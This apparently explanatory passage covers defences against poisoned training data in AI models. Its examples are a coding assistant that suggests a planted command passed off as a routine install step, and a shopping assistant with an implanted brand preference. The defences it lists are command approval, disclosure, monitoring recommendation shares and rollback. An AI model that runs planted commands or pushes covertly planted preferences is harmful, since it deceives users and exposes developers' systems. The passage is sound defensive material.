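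Human approval works best when requests are rare. A developer who has to approve 200 commands a day will soon stop reading them, and the planted command can pass for a routine installation step, which is how some of the poisoned documents described it. The company should let harmless commands through automatically and block the worst ones, including any that download a script and run it before anyone has read it. It should also show the developer the actual command instead of the model's description of it.

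#### Limiting a brand preference

A biased recommendation involves no dangerous action to block unless the assistant can place orders. In that case, the company can require the customer to confirm the product and the price.

Disclosure helps most with interests that the company knows about. If the company earns a commission on brand A's grinder, users should see that beside the recommendation. The company can't disclose a preference that an attacker planted without its knowledge, but it can tell users that a recommendation is based on scraped reviews it did not verify, not on product tests. That notice is accurate whether or not anyone planted anything, though many users will probably ignore it after the first few times.

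The company can further limit the damage by leaving fewer decisions to the model. The assistant can ask about budget and needs, retrieve current prices and specifications from a database the company maintains, and show several suitable grinders with the reasons for each. Such details weakened brand preferences that arose without poisoning and may weaken planted ones too.

The company can also count what the assistant recommends. If brand A's share of grinder recommendations rises from 25% to 45% after a model update, about 90 answers from before the update and 90 from after are usually enough to detect the change. The same kind of log works for code. If the scanner's alarms suddenly cluster in one customer's projects, something in those projects may be a trigger that no tester thought of. The company should keep the previous model ready so that it can switch back at once in that case, while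 it looks for the pages responsible and retrains without them.
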